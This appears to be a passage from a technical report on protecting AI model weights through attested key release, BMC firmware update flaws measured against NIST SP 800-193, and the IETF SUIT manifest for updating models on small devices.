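1. The workload, which is the program that will run the model, creates an RSA key pair and keeps the private key. It supplies the public key as custom data when it requests a signed quote from TDX.
2. Intel Trust Authority checks the quote and returns a signed token, which contains the public key.
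3. The workload sends the token to the broker and requests the model's key.
4. The broker compares the token with its release policy. If every value matches, the broker requests the key from the KMS, which applies a separate policy of its own. If that also allows the release, the broker encrypts the key for the workload.
5. The workload decrypts the response with its private key and uses the model's key to decrypt the model.

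The encryption in step 4 has two layers. If K is the model's key, PK is the workload's public key and SWK is a fresh symmetric key that the broker creates for this one response, the broker sends back two items:

wrapped key = AES-GCM(SWK, K)

wrapped SWK = RSA-OAEP(PK, SWK)

The workload decrypts the second item with its private key to get SWK, then uses SWK to decrypt the first. RSA can encrypt only short messages, so the extra layer lets the broker release secrets of any length, such as a password file or a connection string.

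Because the KMS has its own policy, a mistake in the broker's policy won't necessarily expose the key. The X-ray firm might have its engineers maintain the broker's list of acceptable machines while its security team limits how many times a day the KMS will release the key. Bartock and colleagues describe the KMS's policy but don't give an example.

### How the public key ties the token to one machine

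A token is just a signed piece of text, and anyone who intercepts it can copy it. The public key makes the copy useless.

A TDX quote has only 64 bytes for custom data, and a 2,048-bit RSA public key takes up at least 256, so the quote contains a hash of the key instead. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) describes how this works on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where NIST ran its demonstration. The virtual machine uses SHA-512 to hash the verifier's nonce and the public key together. Azure puts the result into a standard block of data about the virtual machine, and the quote contains a SHA-256 hash of that block. The verifier receives the public key alongside the quote, recalculates the hashes and, if they match, copies the full key into the token.

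Suppose an attacker on another server has copied the X-ray firm's token. There are three things the attacker could try:

- Sending the token to the broker unchanged. The broker encrypts its response with the public key in the token, and the attacker doesn't have the matching private key.
- Replacing the public key in the token with the attacker's own. This breaks Intel's signature on the token.
- Replacing the public key earlier, on its way to the verifier. The new key doesn't match the hash in the quote, and only the processor can sign a quote with a different hash.

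All of this assumes that the private key never leaves the virtual machine. If a bug in the workload leaks the key, the attacker can read the broker's response.

An attacker can also start a different TDX virtual machine, generate a key pair there and obtain a valid token for it. Only the release policy can stop this attack, because the public key gives no protection against it.

### One small model on one virtual machine

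Bartock and colleagues ran the demonstration on a single Azure virtual machine with no GPU. The encrypted model estimates a patient's diabetes risk from eight inputs, including age, blood glucose and body mass index. Its file name suggests a linear regression, which would probably make the whole model about nine numbers. For a sample patient aged 37 with a glucose reading of 128, the model returned "high-risk". The script then cleared the decrypted model from memory.

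The draft gives no performance figures and shows only a successful run. The design's purpose is to refuse the key to the wrong machine, but Bartock and colleagues don't report testing it with one.

The setup was convenient for a demonstration but unlike a real deployment. The broker's address in the log is the one the instructions give for a broker on the same virtual machine as the workload, and the KMS also has a local address, so the key was held in the same place as the workload that needed it. The workload skipped the check of the broker's TLS certificate, so it could not verify that it had reached the real broker. It also had the broker's administrator password, because the same container encrypted the model and created the release policy. A program with that password could presumably rewrite the policy that is supposed to restrict it.

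Bartock and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They warn against keeping secrets in an unencrypted file and note that in production an administrator would encrypt the model before uploading it. Intel's tutorial tells readers not to store actual secrets in the KMS, an open-source development tool called PyKMIP, but Bartock and colleagues don't repeat that warning.

### What the printed policy lets through

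The draft's release policy has two settings. It requires the attestation type to be TDX and sets "enforce_tcb_upto_date" to "false". TCB stands for trusted computing base, which here means the processor microcode, firmware and other software that TDX depends on.

The policy as printed doesn't require an up-to-date TCB, although Bartock and colleagues write twice that it does. A server with a known, unpatched vulnerability could therefore receive the key, the case the X-ray firm most wanted attestation to catch.

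The value may be a leftover default, since an example in Intel's *Note on Key Transfer Policy*, written for an older key broker, also sets the equivalent value to false. Or someone may have wanted to keep the demonstration working. Intel defines a new TCB level whenever a vulnerability requires changes to the platform, and its verifier applies the new level as soon as Intel publishes it, so a server that passed in the morning could fail that afternoon. A tenant can't patch the firmware of a rented server, so a strict check could lock the X-ray firm out of its own model until the data centre installed the update. Intel's verifier also supports less strict policies, which can accept platforms patched since a chosen date or refuse only those with particular security advisories.

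The more serious gap, to my reader's likely surprise, has nothing to do with firmware.

The policy contains no measurement of the workload, so any TDX virtual machine with a valid token would satisfy it, whatever program it was running. The data centre's operator could start a TDX virtual machine of its own, request the key and copy out the decrypted model. It would need the encrypted file, the key's ID and a network route to the broker, but it may well have all three. Unless the KMS's policy or a firewall prevents this, the printed policy doesn't protect the model from the operator, which the design is meant to exclude.

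Bartock and colleagues clearly know what a better policy looks like, because they write that a relying party may require specific hashes of the application's code. Intel's older example includes such a hash. Intel's token already contains most of what a stricter policy would need:

| Claim in the token | What a check would catch |
|---|---|
| MRTD, the virtual machine's initial contents | Altered virtual firmware |
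| RTMR0 | Changed settings in the virtual firmware |
| RTMR1 | A different bootloader or kernel |
| RTMR2 | A different operating-system application |
| Debug status | A virtual machine whose memory the host can read |
| TCB status | Missing security patches |

Someone has to supply the good values that the policy compares measurements against. Google publishes MRTD values for its own virtual machines, but according to Intel, cloud providers don't supply kernel measurements, so the tenant has to collect them from a machine it already trusts. The demonstration's workload is a container that starts after the operating system. Unless the system measures that container into one of the registers, a policy could check every row of the table without verifying which program will receive the key.

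### Passport or background check

Bartock and colleagues call the message flow "passport" in one place and "background check" in another. In the log, the workload fetches its own token and then presents it to the broker, which is the passport pattern. They use the second label because the broker enforces the policy, but a relying party applies its own policy in both patterns.

Intel's broker also supports a true background check, in which the workload requests the key without a token. The broker gets a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the workload, which returns a new quote for the verifier to check. In the passport flow, the broker has to rely on the token's expiry date instead.

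The draft's summary of the preparation steps also mistakenly tells the owner to encrypt the model with the private key. Taken literally, that would let anyone with the public key decrypt it. This is presumably loose wording, since the appendices describe a separate decryption key, which the broker holds in wrapped form. A final version should still correct it.

The draft's three references are an earlier NIST report, a 2009 guide to buying software and a paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium. It cites no IETF, TCG or GlobalPlatform document, even though it depends on the IETF's work. Intel issues its token as a JSON Web Token, an IETF format, and includes claims from the IETF's Entity Attestation Token. Readers would need to know this to replace Intel's verifier with another, but they wouldn't learn it from the draft.

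### What the owner still has to trust

With a strict policy and a separate broker, the design would protect against several threats. Someone who copies the encrypted model from storage can't use it. Other tenants and the cloud provider's administrators can't read the model in memory, provided that TDX works and the platform is patched. An eavesdropper can't read the key on its way to the workload.

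The owner still depends on several parties:

| Party | In the demonstration | What it could do if dishonest or compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Intel | Vouch for a fake machine |
| Verifier | Intel Trust Authority | Issue a valid token for any machine and any public key |
| Key broker | Intel's software, run by the owner | Read the key or release it to anyone |
| Key store | PyKMIP | Read the key |
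| Workload | The demonstration program | Leak the decrypted model |

Intel supplies the first two and wrote the third. The X-ray firm can at least run the broker on its own premises. It should do so because the broker handles the model's key unencrypted before wrapping it. Intel also warns that the broker doesn't encrypt the data in its directories.

By default, Intel's verifier issues a token whether or not the machine satisfied the customer's policies, and the token lists which policies matched and which didn't. A broker that checks only the token's signature would therefore accept a machine that had failed. Customers can choose an option that withholds the token unless every policy matches.

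According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the technology isn't meant to stop attackers with physical access from replaying old memory contents. It also isn't meant to stop the host from denying service, so the data centre can still switch off the X-ray firm's machine.

Patients' data is less protected than the draft suggests. Bartock and colleagues argue that encrypting the model also protects the data it processes from indirect exposure. But encrypting a file on disk doesn't protect an X-ray image in memory, which depends on the virtual machine's isolation. The demonstration's script sends the patient's details to the workload without first checking any attestation. A hospital would want its own proof from attestation before sending images, but the five steps give that proof only to the model's owner.

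### What the largest models would add

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model needs at least two such servers. The release policy then has to cover the GPUs as well as the processor. Intel can already include up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one attestation request, which is roughly one server's worth.

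The owner would also have to divide the weights into parts, called shards, and decide who gets which key. Using one key for all the shards is simple, but a single compromised server then exposes the whole model to anyone who has the encrypted files. Separate keys limit the damage, but the broker must then tell the servers apart, and servers running identical software have identical measurements. The servers must also exchange intermediate results, so each has to check another's attestation before sending it anything. Within a server, the NVLink restriction in the profile by Kostal and colleagues still applies.

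The broker can revoke a key by refusing future requests for it, but it can't take back a key that a machine has already used. The demonstration includes a command to clear the decrypted model from memory, which works only if the workload carries it out. For more control, an owner could require each server to attest again every few hours and have the workload delete the weights if the server fails. The release policy would then have to include the workload's hash, since a modified program could keep the weights past the deadline. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key protects only new copies, because the old key still decrypts the old ones.

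Updates cause a related problem, because a new kernel changes the measurements. The owner has to add the new values to the policy before the update and remove the old ones afterwards, because a server could otherwise return to the vulnerable version and still get the key. The operator can also update the TDX module without restarting the virtual machine, so Intel's token has one field for the TDX version at launch and another for the current version. A broker that checked the machine only at launch wouldn't detect the change.

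NIST's draft has the broker wrap the key with RSA rather than NIST's own post-quantum standard, ML-KEM. If the surrounding TLS connection is also vulnerable to quantum computers, an attacker could record the wrapped key now and decrypt it later, as with the GPU link.

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture closer to this scale. It lets a model provider deliver encrypted weights to a customer's own servers while hiding the weights from the customer, and the provider can access the customer's data only if the customer allows it. The architecture includes GPU attestation, policy-controlled key release and the handling of new model images. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists what to record for each deployment, from GPU firmware and host kernel versions to the digest of the guest image. NIST's draft would benefit from a similar list, because a useful release policy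 has to check those values.

### Attested key release in Microsoft's Azure

Microsoft uses attested key release in a service that runs OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model. The key in this case protects the customer's input, which NIST's demonstration leaves out. Russinovich (2024), in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, describes the design for Microsoft, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A key management service, itself protected by confidential computing, generates key pairs for encrypting prompts and replaces them periodically.
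2. It releases the private keys to confidential virtual machines with GPUs, after verifying that they meet a published release policy.
3. The customer's software fetches the current public keys, along with evidence that the trustworthy key service manages them.
4. It checks this evidence, encrypts the prompt and sends it. Microsoft's load-balancing, authentication and billing systems handle the request without being able to read it.

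Microsoft's preview goes further than NIST's example because the keys rotate, the virtual machines have GPUs, and the customer can check the key service instead of having to trust it. Microsoft says the preview pairs virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, a counterpart to Intel's TDX, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

Prompt encryption uses two public standards. Oblivious HTTP, the IETF's RFC 9458, can hide the customer's identity from the service by sending the request through an intermediary. Hybrid Public Key Encryption, RFC 9180, encrypts the request's contents. The key service and its release policy are Microsoft's own, so a customer who moved to another cloud could keep the encryption format but would need a new way to check who holds the keys.

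Google's Private AI Compute runs large language models across many servers equipped with Google's own TPU accelerators. The servers attest to each other and encrypt the traffic between them. According to The Hacker News (2025), the user's device connects through the Noise protocol, a public design from outside the standards bodies, and the servers use ALTS, Google's own protocol, to reach the machines that hold the model.

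## Firmware updates on AI servers: the Supermicro controller flaws and NIST SP 800-193

The X-ray firm can refuse to send its key to a server with old firmware, but only the data centre's operator can install new firmware. Operators usually do this through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's motherboard. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025), the BMC runs independently of the main processor and lets administrators maintain a server remotely even when it's off. Administrators can use the BMC to restart the server, open a remote console or replace the firmware that starts the main processor.

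An attacker who controls the BMC has the same powers. Malicious code there sits beneath the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't remove it. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, calls persistent control at this level the "holy grail" for an attacker.

The problem is larger in AI clusters because operators tend to send the same BMC image to many near-identical servers. If one controller accepts a malicious image, the others probably will too, and a training run spread across hundreds of servers can stop when a few of them fail.

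The memory of the X-ray firm's confidential virtual machine is encrypted, so the BMC should still be unable to read the weights. But the BMC can turn the server off or damage its firmware, and none of the fourteen pieces of evidence described earlier covers the BMC. A server with a malicious BMC could therefore pass every check in the firm's policy.

### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's guidance on this kind of firmware is SP 800-193. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft, set out three duties, which Regenscheid (2018) kept in the final edition of the same name:

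- **Protection** means that a device accepts only genuine firmware updates and keeps its firmware and important settings from corruption.
- **Detection** means that the device notices when something has corrupted them.
- **Recovery** means that the device can return them to a good state.

The 2017 draft applies these duties to each device separately, including the BMC, the TPM, network cards, disks and even fans with their own microcontroller. It covers GPUs too, but describes them mainly as the device that displays output to a PC user. It also warns that attackers could use a GPU to attack the rest of the system. In an AI server, the GPU holds the model weights, so it is itself a target.

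Each duty needs a root of trust. The *root of trust for update* contains the code that checks signatures and a store of the manufacturer's public keys. The *root of trust for detection* contains what it needs to detect corrupted firmware, and it must keep working after a successful attack on the firmware it checks. The *root of trust for recovery* repairs corrupted firmware. A device too simple to have its own roots of trust can rely on another device, which must then meet the same requirements.

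Regenscheid calls an update authentic if it comes unaltered from its source, usually the manufacturer, and authorised if the owner has given permission to install it. The X-ray firm is neither the source of the update nor the owner of the server it rents. Supermicro, for example, would sign the update, and the data centre would decide when to install it.

Manufacturers can claim one of three levels for a whole platform. A "protected" platform meets the protection rules but may not be able to repair itself, a "recoverable" one can detect corruption and repair it, and a "resilient" one meets the protection rules and can also detect and repair corruption. The claim covers only the critical devices, those the platform needs to start and work fully.

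### Rollback and the choice of recovery version

Rollback, the return to an earlier firmware version, is useful when an update doesn't work properly, but it also lets an attacker bring back a vulnerable version. The 2017 draft says that the update mechanism "shall be capable" of preventing unauthorised rollback to a version with a security weakness. A device can still allow rollback under controls, such as requiring somebody to be physically present. A remote console doesn't count as physical presence, so this control is expensive in a data centre with thousands of servers.

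"Capable" leaves some room. A manufacturer could include rollback protection, ship it switched off and still arguably meet the requirement.

Regenscheid warns of a similar problem with recovery. An administrator's policy may specify the version that the attacker exploited, so the attacker can break in again after the device repairs itself. Fully automatic recovery is faster after a mass attack but can overwrite evidence investigators need. For a large cluster, the best arrangement is probably automatic recovery that first saves a copy of the attacked image, which the draft recommends where practical.

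### The Supermicro flaws

Supermicro makes server motherboards, including boards for GPU servers. In January 2025 it disclosed a flaw in the way its BMCs checked new firmware. Supermicro credited Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research Team with finding this flaw and two memory errors in the same process. Binarly then got past the fix twice:

| Flaw | Made public | Found by | What was wrong |
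|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | NVIDIA | A modified image could pass the signature check |
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | Binarly | The January fix was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | Binarly | Other boards had a similar error in a different version of the check |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | Binarly | The fix for CVE-2025-7937 was incomplete |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | Binarly | The fix for CVE-2025-6198 was incomplete |

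All five have the same underlying cause. As Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, explains, a Supermicro BMC checked an uploaded image in three steps:

1. It read Supermicro's public key from its own flash memory and the signature from the uploaded image.
2. It read a table in the image that listed the signed regions of the firmware, and calculated a single hash of those regions.
3. It used the public key to check the signature against that hash, and allowed the update if they matched.

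In other words, the BMC accepted an image if

Verify(PK, H(r1 || r2 || ... || rn), signature) = true

where PK is the public key and r1 to rn are the regions listed in the table. The cryptography was sound, but the list of regions came from the image itself, before the BMC had established that the image was genuine. A valid signature showed that Supermicro had signed the bytes on the list. It didn't show that the BMC would go on to run those bytes. A customs officer who inspects only the bags that the traveller points to has much the same problem.

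One remedy is to authenticate the description of an update before using it, as the IETF's SUIT manifest does. Supermicro's first two rounds of fixes instead restricted what the table could contain or where it could be. Each round blocked Binarly's or NVIDIA's particular method, but the BMC still read an unverified table. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that on one board, the X12STW-F, the second round also removed the checks that the first had added.

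The January 2026 fix for that board requires the table to be part of the signed content, so changing the table changes the hash and the signature no longer matches. On the other board Ivanov studied, the X13SEM-F, the new code restricts the table so tightly that an attacker can't alter any significant part of the firmware. Ivanov concludes that the validation flaws are fixed on both boards, after more than a year and three rounds of patches.

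### Severity, affected boards and Supermicro's response

Supermicro rated both September flaws 7.2 out of 10, or "high". The score applies to an attacker who can reach the BMC over the network and already has administrator privileges. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) describes how an attacker without those privileges could try to trick an administrator into installing a malicious image.

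The Hacker News (2025) gives CVE-2025-6198 a different score, 6.4. For CVE-2025-12007, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) includes an additional score of 8.4, which assumes local access but no privileges. Supermicro's assumption about privileges fits the published attacks better, since installing BMC firmware normally requires an administrator's account. What the attacker gains matters more to an operator than the score, and the official record for CVE-2025-6198, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), rates the technical impact as "total".

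The September bulletin lists nearly 100 boards and management modules for CVE-2025-6198 and 33 boards for CVE-2025-7937, from several generations of Intel and AMD servers. It doesn't show which are used in GPU servers, so an AI company has to look up each board it uses.

Supermicro confirmed Binarly's findings and released updates. In the third round, Binarly reported the X13SEM-F flaw on 16 October 2025, and Supermicro confirmed it eight days later and made it public on 17 January 2026, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026). Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use of the January 2026 flaws, and it said the same about the others in its earlier bulletins. It also warns that some boards need an intermediate "transition" version before the fixed one, so operators have to update those servers twice.

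### The duties that failed

The failure was mainly in protection, but the X13SEM-F also had problems with detection and rollback. According to Supermicro's documentation, this board has a root of trust for its BMC firmware. Ivanov found that the board checked only the bootloader at start-up, so a modified kernel ran unchecked. He could also install older firmware over a newer version.

| Requirement in the 2017 draft | What Binarly found | How a reviewer could have tested it |
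|---|---|---|
| A signature on each update | Present, usually with RSA-4096 | Read the design documents |
| No way around the signature check | Failed until January 2026 | Study the code or attack it |
| Ability to block rollback to vulnerable versions | Failed on the X13SEM-F until January 2026 | Try to install an old version |
| A check of the firmware before it runs | Covered only the bootloader on the X13SEM-F | Change the kernel on a test board and restart it |

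Recovery was weaker as a result, because a device that doesn't detect a change won't start a repair. Until January 2026, operators of these two boards also had no good firmware version to restore, because Binarly or NVIDIA had shown how to bypass the check in each earlier one.

A reviewer who worked through SP 800-193 would probably have caught the rollback problem in an afternoon, and perhaps the missing kernel check too. The main flaw is harder to catch, because the draft requires that nobody can bypass the update mechanism, the property that failed here, but gives no method for testing it. A reviewer could have confirmed that the BMC used a strong signature algorithm, kept its key in the right place and checked every image, and still have missed the error in the table.

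The draft comes close to addressing the actual mistake in two places. Its background section advises, but does not require, particular care with any untrusted data that firmware reads. It also formally requires treating information from software on the host processor as untrusted, but an administrator can upload a BMC image over the management network without going through the host. A requirement to authenticate all metadata before using it would have covered the Supermicro case directly.

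Leaving it out is defensible, because the guideline has to cover disks, fans, network cards and GPUs, whose image formats have little in common, and a long list of specific mistakes would always be incomplete. But that means SP 800-193 states goals, and somebody else has to check whether a product achieves them.

### What the January 2026 fixes leave open

Ivanov is still concerned that Supermicro uses the same signing key, so old, vulnerable images still have valid signatures. Ivanov's other concern is that the boards now reject those images only because their firmware layout differs from that of the new ones. The rejection works, but it's a side effect of the new checks, and replacing the key would add a second defence.

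The other concern is that the X13SEM-F runs the new validation code in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier code ran in an isolated environment on the BMC. An attacker who gained full control of that operating system could bypass the checks and make the compromise permanent. Ivanov couldn't see why Supermicro had done it this way.

Later flaws make this a practical concern. In June 2026, Supermicro disclosed that an attacker with administrator privileges could run commands on the BMC through its email settings. The red team at CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, found the flaw. It doesn't involve signatures, but several of the affected boards had also needed the January fix. If they use the same design as the X13SEM-F, the email flaw might give an attacker the access needed to get around that fix. Another flaw, CVE-2026-3821, followed a month later and lets an authorised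 attacker run code on the BMC. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) lists it with a score of 8.8.

### The AMI flaw and stolen access

Attackers have already exploited a different kind of BMC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which lets them bypass the login in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to several server makers. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities with known exploitation.

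Signature checks don't stop an attacker who exploits a login flaw from restarting or switching off servers, because neither requires installing firmware. SP 800-193 is therefore of limited help against such attacks. The Supermicro flaws are mostly useful to somebody who already has administrator access, which a login flaw can provide, so the two kinds of flaw are worse together. An operator needs both a secure login and a sound update check, and should keep the BMC's network away from the internet and from tenants.

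### Who checks conformance

Regenscheid makes vendors responsible for the roots of trust they supply. NIST validates cryptographic modules under FIPS 140 but has no equivalent programme for SP 800-193, so claims of conformance usually come from the manufacturer itself. A large customer can demand test results in its contract. The X-ray firm, which rents one server, would have to rely on any test results its data centre had demanded.

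NIST hasn't published a new edition of SP 800-193. In April 2026, the release notice on its website was still for the May 2018 edition. NIST did revise SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, in August 2025 to say more about software updates and patches. One addition covers finding the root cause of update problems, which Supermicro's first two fixes needed. However, the catalogue lists controls for organisations to consider and is not a test of a manufacturer's code.

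The Open Compute Project comes closer to filling the gap. Under its firmware review programme, S.A.F.E., a manufacturer gives its source code to an approved independent reviewer, who looks for vulnerabilities and reports on a specific firmware version. This kind of review is the most likely to find a BMC that reads an unverified table. It still depends on the reviewer's skill, and a review of one version is weak evidence about the next. The X12STW-F, for example, lost its first set of checks in an update meant to make it safer.

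The project is also where AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. Chip makers can build it into processors, GPUs and other chips, where it gives the chip an identity and records measurements of its firmware, as in measured boot. Because the design is public, outsiders can inspect it, which they can't do with most manufacturers' own roots of trust. In a BMC chip, it could help a verifier detect altered firmware that had passed a faulty update check, if the measurements covered the altered part and the verifier had the right reference values. It wouldn't fix the update check, and it can't be added to boards already in use.

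Open designs also have gaps. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for platform roots of trust, explains the three duties of SP 800-193 at some length. But in June 2026, its sections on how the root of trust and the devices connected to it should meet those duties contained only "TBD".

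## Updating a neural network on a small device: the IETF's SUIT manifest

The IETF's SUIT manifest is a signed description of an update. Unlike Supermicro's controllers, a device that uses the manifest checks the signature before reading the description. The IETF designed the format for small connected devices such as sensors, door locks and cameras. Many of these now run a neural network, which the supplier may want to replace several times a year without changing the rest of the software.

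The SUIT working group has published two background RFCs. RFC 9019 (2021) describes an architecture for firmware updates, and RFC 9124 (2022) lists the threats to those updates and the information a manifest needs. The author signs the update and the device checks the signature itself, so neither has to trust the servers in between. An attacker who takes over a download server can withhold an update but can't alter it without the device detecting the change.

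Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, define the manifest itself in draft 37.

### What a manifest contains

An update arrives in an *envelope*, which holds a signature block, the manifest and sometimes the new file as well. The signature block contains a hash of the manifest and one or more signatures over that hash. The manifest contains:

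- a *sequence number*, which goes up with each new manifest
- a list of *components*, the parts of the device that an update can replace, such as firmware, settings or data
- a *digest* (a hash) and usually a size for each new file
- *commands*, which are either *conditions* or *directives*

A condition tests something, such as whether a file matches its digest, without changing anything. A directive performs an action, such as fetching or copying a file. The manifest groups these commands into sequences for fetching, installing, validating, loading and running the new file. A *shared sequence*, which usually holds the compatibility checks, runs before each of the others. Commands only run forwards, without loops, so a very small program can process them.

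The format is compact. One of the draft's examples updates two images and takes up 382 bytes, including its signature. A device can also discard parts it no longer needs, such as the text for human readers, without invalidating the signature, because the manifest keeps a hash of each removable part. In another example, this reduces the envelope from 923 bytes to 333.

Quantum-resistant signatures would change these proportions, since even the smallest ML-DSA signature is more than six times as large as the whole two-image example. Moran and colleagues arranged the envelope so that a device can process a large signature as it arrives, without storing it. A manifest can also carry both a conventional and a quantum-resistant signature during a changeover.

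### A new model for a camera

Suppose a security camera runs firmware from one supplier and a person-detection model from another. The model is a separate file of 300,000 bytes. The last manifest the camera accepted had sequence number 41, and the model supplier now releases number 42. In plain notation, the update looks like this:

```
Signature block
  digest            SHA-256 of the manifest below
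  signature         model supplier's key, over that digest

Manifest
  format version    1
  sequence number   42
  components        0 = [model, active]
                    1 = [model, download]

  shared sequence   select component 0
                    set vendor ID, class ID, digest and size
                    check vendor ID
                    check class ID

  fetch             select component 1
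                    set digest, size and download address
                    fetch the file
                    check digest

  install           select component 0
                    set source = component 1
                    copy the file
                    check digest

  validate          select component 0
                    check digest
```

The firmware doesn't appear in the manifest, so the camera doesn't download it again. The camera also holds a list of permissions that lets the model supplier's key change only components whose names begin with "model". Moran and colleagues recommend managing permissions in one of three ways. The simplest uses a single trusted key for everything, the second uses a list like the camera's, and the third also restricts the commands each key may use.

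If everything goes well, the camera does the following:

1. It checks the signature with the model supplier's public key.
2. It checks that it supports the format version and that 42 isn't lower than 41.
3. It confirms that this key may change both components.
4. It runs the shared sequence, which checks that the model is for this vendor and class of device.
5. It downloads the file into the spare area and compares its hash with the digest.
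6. It copies the file over the active model and checks the hash again.
7. It validates the result and records 42 as its current number.

At each later start-up, the camera can check the model against the same digest before loading it. Checking a signature takes a small processor noticeable time and energy, so after the first check the bootloader may protect the manifest with an authentication code based on its own secret key, which takes less of both to check.

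An attacker who controls the download server could send the camera an old manifest, number 38, whose model misses people in dark clothing. The signature is genuine, but the camera must reject the manifest because 38 is lower than its current number, 42. This rule is stricter than NIST's 2017 draft, which requires only that a device be able to block such a rollback.

The counter works less well with two suppliers, because the draft describes one current number for the whole device. If the firmware supplier numbers its releases 1, 2 and 3, a camera that has accepted model 42 will reject firmware release 4, even if it contains an urgent fix. Both suppliers could use the time in seconds instead, which the draft suggests for convenience, but then firmware signed on Monday won't install after a model signed on Tuesday. The best answer is probably a separate counter for each supplier. The draft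 allows this because it lets the exact rollback logic vary by application, but the camera maker has to design it.

Rollback protection can also hinder the supplier. If model 42 turns out to be worse than model 41, the supplier can't resend the old manifest. It has to sign a new one, number 43, that contains model 41's digest.

**A model for the wrong runtime.** The *runtime* is the part of the firmware that executes the model, and a model built for version 4 may not work on version 3. The class ID can catch this. It is a 128-bit identifier that the manufacturer calculates by hashing its vendor ID together with details of the product:

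class ID = UUID5(vendor ID, "camera C2, runtime 3")

A device can have several class IDs, such as one for its hardware, one for its operating system and one for each application. Moran and colleagues suggest changing the operating system's ID whenever its programming interface changes, and the camera maker could do the same for the runtime. An incompatible update then fails the class check in step 4, before the camera has downloaded anything.

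This depends on both suppliers using the right ID. If the model supplier uses only the ID of the camera's hardware, the check passes and the camera installs a model it can't run. If the model then crashes or times out, the camera may exclude the new manifest and return to the previous one. That fallback is useful, but an attacker who knows how to crash the new model could use it to restore the old one.

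If the connection drops halfway through the download, the partial file is in the spare area and the active model still works. The digest check prevents the camera from installing the partial file. A power cut during the copy in step 6 is more serious, because it can leave half of each model in the active area. The draft requires a device to be able to either resume a manifest or apply it again after a disruption. The camera can repeat the copy because the complete file is still in the spare area, and it can accept manifest 42 a second time because the rule rejects only lower numbers.

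The spare area takes up another 300,000 bytes of storage, which a small microcontroller may not have. The draft allows such a device to write the download over the old file. If the update is interrupted, the device has no working model until a download succeeds, which may be tolerable for a doorbell but not for a safety sensor.

### What the companion drafts add

The basic manifest leaves several functions to separate drafts:

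| Draft | What it adds | Possible use on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted payloads | Encryption of the file and delivery of the key | Hiding the model's weights from anyone who copies the download |
| Multiple trust domains | Manifests that depend on other manifests | Approving one combination of firmware and model |
| Update reports | A record of the commands and their results | Finding out why an update failed |
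| Update management | Checks on version, expiry date and battery, plus scheduled waiting | Installing the model at night, and only on runtime 3 |

The model supplier has the same reason as the X-ray firm to encrypt its weights. A signature doesn't stop an eavesdropper from copying an update sent in clear text. *TinyML Security* (2024), which examines attacks on machine learning in microcontrollers, warns of this copying.

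The trust-domains draft offers another solution to the problem of two suppliers. A manifest can call another manifest much as a program calls a subroutine. The camera maker could publish a top-level manifest with the digests of both suppliers' manifests, after testing the two together. The camera maker would then control one sequence of numbers for the whole camera, but the model supplier would have to wait for the camera maker before each release.

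The reporting draft lets a developer who has the manifest reconstruct what the device decided and did. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025) announced the draft's approval on 9 December 2025 and described its implementations as "planned".

The draft *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) represents a version as a list of whole numbers, so the model supplier could require a runtime version of at least [3] and lower than [4]. This range covers every 3.x release. A single class ID would cover them all only if the camera maker kept it unchanged from one release to the next. Other commands can make the device wait for a time of day, a network connection or an update to another device.

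All of these extensions are optional, and a device must reject a manifest that contains a command it doesn't support. If the model supplier adds a version check, older cameras without that feature will reject the whole update, so the supplier has to know what each camera supports before sending an update.

An expiry date can stop a camera from installing an out-of-date manifest but not from running an old model, so an attacker who blocks every update can still keep the camera on version 41.

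Moran and Takayama also recommend including a software identifier in each manifest. The update system could then give an attestation verifier some of the reference values it needs by listing the software expected on each device. They warn that this list would also help an attacker find devices with known flaws, so operators should treat it as sensitive.

### Experiments on microcontrollers

The best-known use of SUIT for neural networks on microcontrollers is RIOT-ML, by Huang, Zandberg, Schleiser and Baccelli. It extends RIOT, an open-source operating system for small devices, with tools for running models and updating them over the air. According to *TinyML Security*, the network stack, the SUIT code and the cryptographic libraries together take up about 55 KB of storage.

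The 55 KB total is about a fifth of the storage on a microcontroller with 256 KB, or a twentieth on one with 1 MB. A connected device needs a network stack anyway, so SUIT itself adds less than 55 KB. *TinyML Security* describes the total as acceptable, which seems right for all but the smallest devices. It also calls SUIT a standard protocol described in RFC 9019, but that RFC describes only the architecture, and the manifest format is still a draft.

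RIOT-ML is good evidence that SUIT can fit on a microcontroller, but weaker evidence that an ordinary camera maker would find SUIT easy to adopt, because Zandberg is an author of both RIOT-ML and the manifest draft.

The way developers build a model into a device strongly affects how much software an update must replace. *U-TOE* (2023) presents an earlier RIOT toolkit that converts a neural network into C code, compiles it together with the operating system and writes the result to the board. Because the model isn't a separate component in that design, updating it requires a new firmware image.

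*Device management and network connectivity as missing elements in TinyML landscape* (2023) gives an example of this approach outside SUIT. A device in the field reported unusual readings, caused by vertical movement that its model didn't recognise. The developers recorded training data for that movement in the laboratory, retrained the model, and compiled it into new firmware that they could send over LwM2M, a device-management protocol. The device had to restart to use the new firmware.

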